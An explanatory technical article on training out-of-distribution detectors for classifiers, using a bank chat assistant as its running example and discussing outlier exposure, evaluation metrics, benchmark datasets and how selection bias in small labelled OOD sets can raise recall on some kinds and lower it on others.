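# Training out-of-distribution detectors on synthetic examples: mixup, language-model generation, and selection bias in small labelled sets

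## What an out-of-distribution detector does and why its training examples are scarce

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector identifies inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a classifier's training data. The classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, so an input that belongs to none of them still receives a label, often with high confidence. The detector scores each input and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The system can then decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase, or refer the input to a person. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention diagnostic software that would classify an unknown disease as a known one, and self-driving cars that should return control to the driver in an unfamiliar scene.

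Suppose a bank's chat assistant can report a balance, move money between accounts, replace a lost card and explain a failed top-up, and a text classifier decides which of these a customer wants. If a customer asks to open a joint account, which the assistant can't do, a classifier without a detector picks the closest-looking option, perhaps the transfer, and the assistant asks how much money to move. With a detector, the assistant replies that it can't open the account and lists what it can do. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) use a similar personal-finance assistant as an example in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, and they call such requests inevitable because most users don't fully know what a system supports. Researchers on dialogue systems call each kind of request an intent and an unsupported request "out of scope", which is another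 name for OOD. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies the same framing to agents built on large language models, where a request is out of scope if it falls outside the agent's job.

### New meanings, new styles, and distance from the known

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so they belong to known classes, which have training examples. An unseen class is one that first appears when the system is in use. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. Training labels run from 1 to K, and test labels add one more, K+1, which covers every unseen class. The goal is to minimise expected error over all K+1 labels, so a detector falls short if it catches joint-account requests but also rejects half the balance enquiries.

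A message can be unusual in its meaning or only in its style. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. The joint-account request is a semantic shift. A balance enquiry in heavy slang is a background shift, because the wording is new but the correct label is on the list.

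Which detector works better depends on the kind of shift. Arora and his co-authors compared a classifier's own confidence with a language model's estimate of how probable the text is. They scored both by AUROC, a measure explained below on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the OOD inputs were held-out classes of news articles, confidence scored 78.9 and the language model 60.2. When they were a second collection of film reviews given to a sentiment classifier, the language model scored 97.9 and confidence 66.2. But the classifier still labelled 92.0% of those reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of in-distribution reviews, so a detector that flagged them would mostly have discarded correct answers. The bank needs a detector that flags semantic novelty, and one that reacts to slang would flag messages unnecessarily.

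Some definitions of OOD are broader. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, also counts a photograph of a dog whose breed is missing from the training set, even though "dog" is a known class. It separates near OOD inputs, which are close to the training data and easy to confuse with it, from far OOD inputs, which are very different and easy to detect. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image classifiers, instead calls OOD data near if they differ from ID data only in meaning, and far if they also differ plainly in style or domain. These criteria can disagree. If a customer asks the bank's assistant for a weather forecast in the same casual English as everyone else, the request is far OOD by the first criterion, because its topic is so different, but near OOD by the second, because its style is the same. For short messages like this, distance from the training data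 is the more useful criterion.

Near-OOD messages are harder to detect than off-topic ones. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) contrast a request for an unsupported banking service, which is near OOD, with a request to a bank for online television, which is off-topic. They trained several pretrained text models on five examples per known banking class. RoBERTa flagged 97.0% of the off-topic messages but 78.4% of the unsupported banking requests. To test whether shared vocabulary explained the confusions, they masked the words that confusable pairs of classes had in common, and most of the confusions remained. One message about a water bill was still assigned to a known class with 0.84 confidence after its key words were masked.

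### Two ways to train on OOD examples

Suppose the bank has some messages that it knows to be OOD. The direct use of them is to add a class called "other" to the K known ones and train an ordinary classifier on K+1 labels. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{K+1} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(h_i,\,c_i)\in D}\log\frac{\exp\left(\Phi_{c_i}(h_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp\left(\Phi_{j}(h_i)/\tau\right)}$$

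D is the whole training set, ID and OOD examples together, and |D| is its size. The vector h_i represents message i, and c_i is the message's label. In their system, h_i is a list of 768 numbers from BERT, a pretrained text encoder. S is the set of K known classes plus "other". Φ_j(h_i) is the raw score, or logit, that the classifier gives to label j. The temperature, τ, is a positive number, and a small τ magnifies the differences between logits. The fraction is the probability of the correct label, and the loss is the average of its negative logarithm.

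For example, a classifier with three labels, "balance", "transfer" and "other", might give a message logits of 2, 1 and 0. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the message was a balance enquiry, it adds 0.41 to the training loss. If it was OOD, it adds 2.41, and training raises the "other" logit for similar messages. At test time, the classifier flags a message as OOD by predicting "other", which requires no threshold, though the probability of "other" can also serve as a score.

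Outlier exposure keeps the K original classes and adds none. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier to be undecided on OOD examples, in the sense that its probabilities are close to equal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{OE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\left[H(U; f(x'))\right]$$

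$$H(U; f(x')) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log f_c(x')$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average. The first term is the usual classification loss on the ID data D_in, where x is an input, y is its class, and f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives that class. In the second term, x′ is an example from D_out, the set of inputs treated as OOD, and H is the cross-entropy between U, the uniform distribution over the K classes, and the classifier's output. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts; Hendrycks and his co-authors used 1.0 for text and 0.5 for images. With four classes, H is smallest, at 1.39, when each class gets a probability of 0.25. It rises to 3.46 when one class gets 0.97 and the others get 0.01 each.

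The (K+1)-class loss puts all OOD inputs under one label, even those with little in common, such as a request for jazz and a request for a mortgage. Outlier exposure only penalises confident predictions on OOD examples, so it also needs a score and a threshold to decide which inputs to flag. A third method, which Larson and his team also tried, uses a separate binary model to label each input ID or OOD before it reaches the classifier. All three methods learn what counts as OOD from the examples supplied.

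### Scores and thresholds on ten messages

The simplest OOD score is one minus the classifier's highest class probability, so low confidence gives a high score. Other scores measure distance. For example, *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) represents each known class by a few clusters. It divides the message's distance from each cluster's centre by that cluster's radius, and flags the message if the smallest ratio exceeds 1. The same measures of quality apply to every score. Here are ten messages to the bank with invented scores, five ID and five OOD.

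| Message | Truth | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| play some jazz | OOD, far | 0.90 |
| will it rain tomorrow | OOD, far | 0.85 |
| my top-up was there and now it isn't | ID | 0.65 |
| open a joint account | OOD, near | 0.60 |
| raise my overdraft limit | OOD, near | 0.50 |
| which mortgage can I afford | OOD, near | 0.40 |
| my card has vanished | ID | 0.30 |
| why did my top-up fail | ID | 0.20 |
| put 50 pounds in my savings | ID | 0.10 |
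| what's my balance | ID | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.45, the detector flags the top five messages. These include four of the five OOD messages, so recall, the share of OOD inputs flagged, is 80%. They also include one of the five ID messages, so the false positive rate, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 40%, because the detector then misses the three near OOD messages.

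AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID one. The table has 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID message. The OOD message scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the oddly worded top-up complaint scores higher than a banking request. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88, which many papers report as 88.

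Hendrycks and his co-authors applied outlier exposure to a classifier of newsgroup posts, using sentences from Wikipedia as the OOD training examples. Average AUROC over several kinds of OOD text rose from 82.7 to 97.7, and the false positive rate at 90% recall fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

Larson and his colleagues prioritize recall, because a missed OOD request produces a completely wrong reply, while a false alarm only prompts the customer to try again. Whether that priority is right depends on the share of messages that are OOD. If 5 messages in 100 are OOD, a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate catches 4 of them and turns away 19 customers whose requests the bank does support. Recall and AUROC don't show this problem because they don't change with the share of OOD inputs.

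Papers also differ on whether OOD or ID counts as the "positive" class, and the choice can greatly change a reported result. In the example above OOD is positive, as it is for Hendrycks and his co-authors, while Lang and colleagues describe ID as the usual positive class. One common metric is the false positive rate at 95% recall. If OOD is positive, the detector must catch all five OOD messages in the table, and it then also flags one of the five ID messages, so the rate is 20%. If ID is positive, the detector must accept all five ID messages, and it then also accepts three of the five OOD messages, so the rate is 60%. AUROC is 0.88 either way, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

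Definitions in words can also be misleading. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora et al., 2019) describes its false positive rate as the fraction of flagged inputs that are ID. It reports a rate of 100% at 95% recall, which would be impossible under that definition, so the numbers presumably follow the standard one.

### The test collections

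CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues, is one of a handful of datasets that recur. It has 22,500 ID queries in 150 classes across ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope (OOD) queries. Only 100 of the OOD queries are for training, with another 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some are crowd workers' failed attempts to write a query for a known class, and the rest answer prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. BERT classified the ID queries with about 96% accuracy, but no method in the original experiments flagged more than 66% of the OOD ones. Most of the OOD queries are also far from any one domain. Of the 100 that Zhang and colleagues read, 4 were about banking and none were about credit cards.

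*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Banking dataset, also called BANKING77. It has 13,083 customer-service queries from a single domain, divided into 77 fine-grained classes. For example, "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" and "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belong to different classes. The dataset has no OOD queries.

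StackOverflow doesn't either. It consists of 20,000 titles of programming questions under 20 tags, including Excel, Matlab and Haskell. *Self-Taught Convolutional Neural Networks for Short Text Clustering* (2017) sampled the titles from a Kaggle competition for a purpose unrelated to OOD detection.

The ROSTD dataset combines out-of-distribution sentences with in-distribution text from an existing set of requests about things like alarms and the weather. Gangal and colleagues had annotators read examples of every known class and then write roughly 4,590 sentences that belonged to none of them. Two new annotators checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

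When a dataset has no OOD text, researchers hold out some of its classes. Zhan and colleagues pick 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes at random as known, remove the others from training, and use them as the OOD inputs at test time. At 25%, Banking has about 19 known classes and 58 unseen ones. The practice takes little effort and is still standard; Xu and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments. Larson and his team object that held-out classes are few and coherent, whereas real users can ask about anything.

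Gangal and colleagues add that sentences written to be OOD are harder to detect than held-out classes. Their results only partly support this. A plain confidence score reached an AUROC of 70.8 on ROSTD, compared with 93.5 on held-out classes from another dataset, SNIPS, but their best method did slightly better on ROSTD (98.2) than on SNIPS (95.8). Choosing test inputs that make a good result meaningful is a separate problem.

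### Why no collection is complete, and what to do instead

No one can list everything that falls outside the bank's set of known requests. Gangal and colleagues call OOD an open class, and they mention slang, rhetorical questions and mixtures of languages as things that a limited training set is unlikely to capture. They also expect an imbalance between ID and OOD data to grow, because ID data keep accumulating as a system gains users and learns new classes, and people cannot keep writing OOD examples in proportion.

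OOD examples are also slow to collect, because whoever labels a query must know all the known classes well enough to be sure that it fits none of them. When Larson and his team asked crowd workers specifically for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

An alternative to training a detector is to ask a large language model whether a query is out of scope. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of CLINC150 classes and allowed it to answer "out of scope". It flagged 85.6% of the OOD queries with no training examples, while a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset, including its labelled OOD queries, flagged 58.1%. However, the language model was less accurate on the known classes, at 89.2% against 96.0%, and its median response time was 981 milliseconds against 2.4. A small trained detector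 is therefore still useful for a busy service that must respond immediately, at least as a filter in front of the larger model, and training it requires OOD examples.

Methods are usually grouped by the data they require, a division that comes from the survey by Lang and colleagues. Some need OOD data, either in quantity or as a small seed set. Others use only ID data with class labels, and a few use only ID data without labels. Among the methods that use labelled ID data, some try to improve representations and scores without using OOD examples. Others create or borrow inputs, called pseudo-OOD examples, to stand in for real OOD ones during training. Lu and colleagues' survey, which concentrates on images, includes a similar category called "OOD synthesis".

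For the bank this comes down to four things it could do, alone or together:

- Label a few real OOD messages from its logs. These are genuine, but a small set can over-represent some kinds of request and omit others, the selection bias that Lang and colleagues warn of.
- Borrow sentences from unrelated corpora, such as film reviews or encyclopedia articles. They cost almost nothing, and most are far OOD.
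- Mix the internal representations of two messages from different known classes, say a lost card and a failed top-up, and treat the point in between as OOD. This is mixup, and it needs no new text.
- Generate new text, by altering phrases in known messages or by having a language model write requests that the bank does not support.

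## Deciding whether to train on a few labelled out-of-distribution examples

The bank's own chat logs are the most direct source of OOD training examples. Suppose its staff read a month of messages and mark 100 as OOD. Training on those 100 will very likely help the detector flag more messages of the same kinds. It can also make the detector worse on other kinds, sometimes much worse than a detector trained without any OOD examples. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on which kinds the staff happened to find and how often the others will come up.

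### Why reweighting cannot repair a missing kind

Divide the possible OOD messages into kinds, such as requests for music, for a bigger overdraft or for a mortgage. Let p_k(x) be the distribution of messages of kind k. The OOD messages that the detector meets in use and the ones that the staff labelled are then two mixtures of these kinds:

$$P_{use}(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(x) \qquad\qquad P_{lab}(x)=\sum_k \rho_k\,p_k(x)$$

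Here π_k is the share of kind k among the OOD messages the detector receives after deployment, and ρ_k is its share of the labelled set. The labelled set has selection bias when these shares differ. If r_k is the detector's recall on kind k, its recall after deployment is the sum of π_k r_k over all kinds. A test on the labelled set instead gives the sum of ρ_k r_k. The two sums can differ greatly however large the labelled set is.

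When only the proportions are wrong, there is a standard repair, which is to give each labelled example of kind k a weight of π_k/ρ_k during training. Say that 80 of the 100 labelled messages are about weather and music and 20 are about overdrafts, while in use the shares are 40% weather and music, 30% overdrafts and 30% mortgages. The weather and music messages get a weight of 0.5 and the overdraft messages a weight of 1.5. For mortgages the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero, and there is no message to attach it to. In general, the average loss ℓ on OOD messages in use splits into two sums:

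$$\mathbb{E}_{use}[\ell]=\sum_{k:\,\rho_k>0}\rho_k\,\frac{\pi_k}{\rho_k}\,\mathbb{E}_k[\ell]\;+\sum_{k:\,\rho_k=0}\pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_k[\ell]$$

𝔼_k[ℓ] is the average loss on messages of kind k. Weighted training examples can estimate the sum on the left but contain no information about the sum on the right, so the detector's recall on mortgage requests depends on how well it generalizes from the other kinds. Computing the weights also requires π_k, which the bank could estimate only from a representative sample of OOD messages, and having that sample would make the weights unnecessary.

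Labelled sets miss some kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) example because people label what they notice. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of equipment monitoring, notes that failure archives over-represent severe and easily identified failures and often omit slow drifts. In one of its examples, a supervised model missed a downward drift in a sensor because no such failure had occurred in the training period. Likewise, the bank's staff would find the messages where the assistant obviously failed, but a customer who asked about mortgages, got a plausible answer about savings and gave up would leave little trace. Public datasets such as CLINC150 will not fill this gap, because hardly any of their OOD queries concern banking.

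Lang and colleagues warn that a small set of OOD examples "may lead to serious selection bias issues" and so hurt generalisation. Their survey presents no new empirical results, and they cite no source for this claim. They also don't specify a baseline for comparison. A biased sample is almost certain to be worse than a representative one, but the bank can't get a representative one. It has to choose between the biased sample and no OOD examples, so it needs to know whether training on the sample can reduce recall compared with training without it.

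### Relative scoring bias: the same detector at 92% and at 33%

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) made this comparison in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. Anomaly detection researchers say "normal" for ID and "anomaly" for OOD, and they usually treat all the ID data as one class, without the class labels that a bank's classifier would have. The question about labelled examples is otherwise the same.

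Ye and her co-authors compare two detectors at the same false positive rate, because any detector can raise its recall by flagging more of everything. For each detector, they take the scores of a set of ID inputs and put the threshold where the desired share of them, say 5%, lies above it. The relative scoring bias is the difference in recall that remains:

$$\xi(s,s')=\mathrm{Recall}(s',\tau')-\mathrm{Recall}(s,\tau)$$

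The score function s and threshold τ belong to the reference detector, for example one trained only on ID data, and s′ and τ′ belong to the detector trained with labelled OOD examples. Despite the name, a positive relative scoring bias means the second detector performs better than the reference. Relative scoring bias measures how selection bias in the labelled set affects the detector, and this effect can be positive on one kind of OOD input and negative on another.

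If the scores follow bell curves, ξ has a simple formula. Let the reference detector's ID scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and its OOD scores mean μ_a and standard deviation σ_a. Write 1 − q for the false positive rate and Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The threshold is then τ = μ₀ + σ₀Φ⁻¹(q), and the share of OOD inputs below it, which the detector misses, is Φ((τ − μ_a)/σ_a). The relative scoring bias is the reference detector's share of misses minus the other detector's:

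$$\xi(s,s')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau'-\mu'_a}{\sigma'_a}\right),\qquad \tau'=\mu'_0+\sigma'_0\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Suppose that all scores have a standard deviation of 1, ID scores have a mean of 0, and the false positive rate is 5%, which puts the threshold at 1.645. OOD messages come in two kinds, A and B. Before labelled training, both have a mean score of 2, which gives a recall of 64%. The bank then trains on labelled examples of A alone, which raises the mean score of A to 4 and lowers that of B to 1.

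| | Recall on A | Recall on B | Overall, if A is 90% of OOD | Overall, if A is 10% of OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ID data only | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on ID data and A | 99% | 26% | 92% | 33% |

The relative scoring bias is +35 points on A and −38 points on B. Training on A helps overall only if A makes up more than about 52% of the OOD messages in use. The bank can't tell from its labelled set whether that is the case, because a validation set that contains only A gives a recall of 99% either way.

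After training, the scores for a mixture of A and B have two peaks, so the formula applies to each kind separately, not to the mixture. Ye and colleagues found that scores were roughly bell-shaped on synthetic data but less so on real data, where it is safer to count the flagged examples directly.

### How many examples it takes to measure the difference

In practice the bank would estimate ξ from a finite validation set, and Ye and colleagues prove how large a set is enough. Let n be the number of inputs in it, α the share of them that are OOD, ε the largest acceptable error in ξ, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding that error. A sufficient size is

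$$n\;\ge\;\frac{8}{\epsilon^2}\left[\log\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2+\frac{T}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

The left-hand term in the brackets covers the error in recall, which comes from having few OOD examples. The right-hand term covers the error in the thresholds, which come from the ID examples. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the score distributions rise, since a small error in the threshold matters more where many scores lie close to it. (The paper builds T from a ratio that would change if every score were doubled, although recall would not. Its proof supports a product instead, and the left-hand term is unaffected.)

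For an OOD share of 10%, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 8/ε² is 800, the logarithm is 4.37 and the squared fraction is 361. Their product is about 1.26 million validation examples, before adding anything for the thresholds. This bound is very loose. If the two thresholds are fixed in advance, about 880 OOD examples, or 8,800 examples in all, are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. In the paper's simulations, the estimates already narrowed clearly as the validation set grew from 100 to 10,000 examples. The theorem is more useful for showing how the data requirement scales. Halving the error requires about four times as much data, and so does halving the OOD share when that share is small.

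Even the looser requirement is hard to meet with a small labelled set. If the bank has 20 labelled overdraft requests and the true recall on such requests is 64%, chance alone can move the measured recall by about 21 points in either direction.

A larger problem is that the theorem assumes the labelled examples are an unbiased sample of the OOD inputs met in use. Selection bias violates that assumption, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't fix it. Even a million labelled examples of kind A would only let us estimate the 99% more precisely, without giving any information about the 26%.

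### Shirts, sneakers and radio signals

Ye and colleagues then measured the effect on real data, using six detectors. Two train only on ID data. Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map ID inputs close to a central point, and it scores an input by its distance from that point. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct ID inputs, and it scores an input by its reconstruction error. The other four are versions of these two that also train on labelled OOD examples. Deep SAD, for instance, is Deep SVDD with an added term that pushes the labelled OOD examples away from the centre.

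The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of ten types of clothing), StatLog (satellite images of six types of ground) and a collection of mobile-spectrum measurements with four types of radio misuse. In each experiment, one class was ID, another supplied the labelled OOD examples, and the researchers tested on every OOD class separately at a 5% false positive rate. Fashion-MNIST had 600 labelled OOD images and 6,000 ID images, and the spectrum data had 2,000 labelled OOD measurements and 20,000 ID ones. These labelled sets weren't tiny, so any damage came more from their covering only one OOD class than from their size.

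The table below shows average recall over 100 runs with tops as the ID class. The column without OOD training is for Deep SVDD, and the other columns are for Deep SAD.

| OOD class | No OOD training | Trained on shirts | Trained on sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
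| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

After training on shirts, which look much like tops, the detector could flag shirts, pullovers and coats, nearly all of which it had missed before. But it lost most of its ability to flag boots and sneakers, which look nothing like tops and had been among the easiest classes to flag. Average recall on the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would hide rises and falls of more than 60 points in individual classes.

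The same thing happened with the spectrum data. When the researchers trained on a narrowband signal that closely resembled normal use, recall on the two narrowband types rose from about 2 or 3% to 99% and 93%, but recall on the two wideband types fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. On StatLog, with very damp grey soil as the ID class and damp grey soil as the labelled OOD class, recall rose by 47 points on grey soil but fell by 21 points on ground with vegetation stubble.

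Training on sneakers, which are very unlike tops, did almost no harm. Recall rose to at least 99% on all three kinds of footwear and from 49% to 80% on bags, but stayed at 11% on shirts and 13% on pullovers and coats. In the spectrum data, training on a wideband signal changed recall by at most 3 points for any type, because the detector already flagged the wideband types and learned nothing about the narrowband ones.

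Ye and colleagues suggest that this happens because OOD examples that resemble ID data force a large change in the score function, which affects other classes unevenly. They don't test this directly. Similarity between classes predicts only part of the result. By the paper's measure, a distance between images, sandals are further from shirts than boots are, yet training on shirts lowered recall by 63 points on boots and only 4 on sandals. The size of the drop also depends on the type of detector. Training an autoencoder on the same shirts lowered its recall on boots by only 8 points, from 98% to 90%.

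A detector most often misses near OOD messages, such as the request for a bigger overdraft, so the bank has the most reason to train on those. But if text behaves like these images, they are also the examples most likely to harm recall on everything else. Labelled requests for jazz would be safer to train on, but the detector probably flags those already.

Mixing the two sources of examples worked much better than using either alone. With shirts and sneakers in equal parts, average recall on the seven classes outside the training set was 66%, compared with 35% without OOD training. The exact proportions hardly mattered. Even when sneakers made up only a tenth of the labelled examples, recall was 100% on sneakers (up from 12% with no sneakers), 87% on boots (up from 29%) and 84% on sandals (up from 26%). When collecting examples, a few messages of a new kind therefore help more than many further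 messages of a familiar one. But recall on trousers fell from 32% to 10% or less in every mixture, because adding a kind of example restored recall on similar kinds, and the training set contained nothing similar to trousers.

### A classifier that learned to flag blue

Recall figures show that a detector fails on unlabelled kinds, but not what it learned instead. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with coloured images of handwritten digits. The ID data were all red digits and the digit one in any colour, so a green seven was OOD. One classifier trained on the ID data, with coloured letters as outliers, and reached an AUROC of 98. A second trained on the ID data and real OOD digits, but only blue ones, and reached an AUROC of 75 over OOD digits of all colours.

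The researchers then generated counterfactual images, which are copies of OOD images changed as little as possible to make the detector accept them as ID. The changes show which features the detector's decision depended on. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator either turned the digit red or turned it into a one, the two correct ways to make it ID. For the classifier trained on blue digits, the generator roughly succeeded with a blue zero, but its results for a cyan five and a yellow eight looked nothing like ID images. This classifier had mostly learned to associate blue with OOD, so an image in another colour could pass without a sensible correction.

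A text detector could take a similar shortcut. If every labelled OOD message in the bank's logs came from the month a mortgage advertisement ran, the word "mortgage" would be enough to separate them from the ID messages, and training would not require the detector to learn anything else.

The paper describes this bias as previously unreported, although Ye and colleagues had measured much the same effect three years earlier. Its new contribution is the counterfactual images. The drop from 98 to 75 comes from a single dataset built to make the shortcut easy, and the two training sets differed in content as well as range of colours, since one contained letters and the other digits. The result shows that a narrow labelled set can do this much damage, but not how often it does.

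### When a few outliers are enough

Other experiments make a small OOD set look much more useful. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested image detectors with one class as ID and all other classes in the dataset as OOD. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the ID images from random images of other things, none of which came from the OOD classes in the test. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best earlier detector had an average AUROC of 91.6. The classifier reached 97.7 when trained with all the available outliers, and about 256 random outliers were enough for it to beat the earlier detector.

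In another experiment, the researchers drew all the outliers from a single class, and the classifiers still performed well on average. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't cars, even though the test contained no beavers. Adding more classes of outliers improved the results further.

When trained with the best single outlier image for each class, a detector averaged 79.3 on ten ImageNet classes. The researchers found those images by searching for the ones that gave the best results on the test set, which nobody choosing outliers for a real system can do. The same search, run in reverse, found single outliers that lowered the ordinary classifier's average to 26.3, far below the 50 expected from random guessing. One example can therefore help or do serious harm, and the person choosing it has no direct way to tell which.

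These results and those of Ye and colleagues can both be right, because a set's size doesn't determine whether it is biased. A set of 256 images drawn at random from thousands of categories contains nearly as many kinds as images, whereas the 600 shirts were all of one kind. Distance from the ID data matters as well. Beavers differ from cars roughly as much as sneakers differ from tops, and neither did harm. In their search for single outliers, Liznerski and colleagues noticed that the worst ones more often had colours similar to those of the ID images, which fits the finding about shirts.

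Liznerski and colleagues mostly report AUROC averaged over many classes. That average can stay level while scores rise for some classes and fall sharply for others, as happened with the detector trained on shirts.

The 2022 paper also reports cases where a few outliers were of less help. When the ID data combined many classes (all but one in the dataset), the detectors needed more outliers to do well. Random photographs were of little use for finding small manufacturing defects, such as a damaged screw. The better of the two detectors scored about 70, compared with about 99 for specialised methods, and adding more photographs barely helped. On Fashion-MNIST, where Ye and colleagues saw the harm from shirts, training with outliers was barely better than training without them (87.3 compared with 86.3 for one pair of detectors).

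The bank's case is outside these limits. Its ID data could span 77 classes, as in the Banking dataset, and its difficult OOD messages differ only slightly from known requests. Training on a few random sentences should help the bank's detector recognise requests for jazz, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with requests about overdrafts.

A hypersphere classifier depends less than an ordinary classifier on the choice of training outliers, but it can still miss other kinds of outlier. Liznerski and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier did worse when there were fewer than about 32 training outliers, or 8 on one dataset. An ordinary classifier draws a boundary between the ID data and the outliers it has seen, and counts everything on the ID side as ID, including regions with no training data. A hypersphere classifier also pulls the ID data together around a centre, so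 inputs far from the centre count as OOD even if no labelled example resembles them. But it was one of the six detectors that Ye and colleagues tested, and after training on shirts its recall on boots was 27%, slightly lower than Deep SAD's.

Another option is to use a pretrained model. Liznerski and colleagues also used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, by comparing each image with two captions, "a photo of something" and one naming the ID class. With no outliers and no further training, CLIP scored 99.9 on the 30 ImageNet classes but only 59.0 on handwritten digits, so a pretrained model can replace outliers only where its own training covers the subject. Training CLIP on outliers raised its score on digits to 96.0.

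### Large auxiliary sets help less when they resemble the wrong things

A very large set of borrowed data can be unrepresentative of future OOD inputs, just as a small labelled set can. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting OOD text, explains that outlier exposure uses a large and diverse collection, such as text from the web, as a substitute for fully representative training data, which are hard to find.

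Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data. Outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 94.4 to 98.6. They also ran harder tests in which the OOD images belonged to new categories closely related to the known ones. For these tests, the auxiliary images came from either Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, or YFCC15M, a much broader collection of about 15 million photographs.

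| Test (easier / harder unseen classes) | No auxiliary images | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Bird species | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |

On ImageNet, Places helped slightly and YFCC15M hurt slightly. On birds, both hurt considerably, and adding millions of photographs did not change this. Street photographs carry little information about how an unfamiliar bird species differs from a familiar one.

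To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues measured the distance, in the model's internal representation, from each OOD test image to its nearest neighbours in the auxiliary set. Detection got worse as the average distance grew, on both small and large datasets. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with YFCC15M in place of the 300,000 random images, and the results did not improve. The evidence is a correlation across a modest number of datasets that also differ in other ways, but it fits the shirt and sneaker results, where training helped most on the classes closest to the labelled examples.

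Some very high scores may overstate how well a detector would work in use, because the auxiliary images it trained on may happen to resemble the OOD images in the test. The 98.6 on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect such an overlap.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure with natural images similarly improved a CIFAR-10 classifier on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like natural images. There is still little guidance on which outliers to choose. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods that mark unfamiliar objects in road scenes, found that few researchers had examined how the choice of outliers affects detection.

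The bank therefore can't make up for missing banking requests with encyclopedia articles or film reviews, which are mostly far OOD.

### Biased examples also mislead the choice of model

Besides training on labelled OOD examples, developers use them to decide when to stop training and which detector to deploy. Selection bias affects those decisions too.

Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, examined this for detectors that look for anomalous nodes in a network, such as fraudulent accounts. Each detector trained on 50 anomalies of one class, with 30 more from that class for validation, and had to find anomalies of every class. The researchers scored every training run twice, at the point where the detector did best on the test data and at the point where it did best on the validation data. Published results often use the test data to choose that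 point, but a developer can only use the validation data.

On three small networks whose "anomalies" were relabelled minority classes, the paper's own detector lost 4.5 to 8.0 points of AUROC when the choice was based on validation data. A competing detector, DEMO, fell from 88.8 to 77.4 on one of them. The leading method also changed on two of the seven networks where all three detectors could run.

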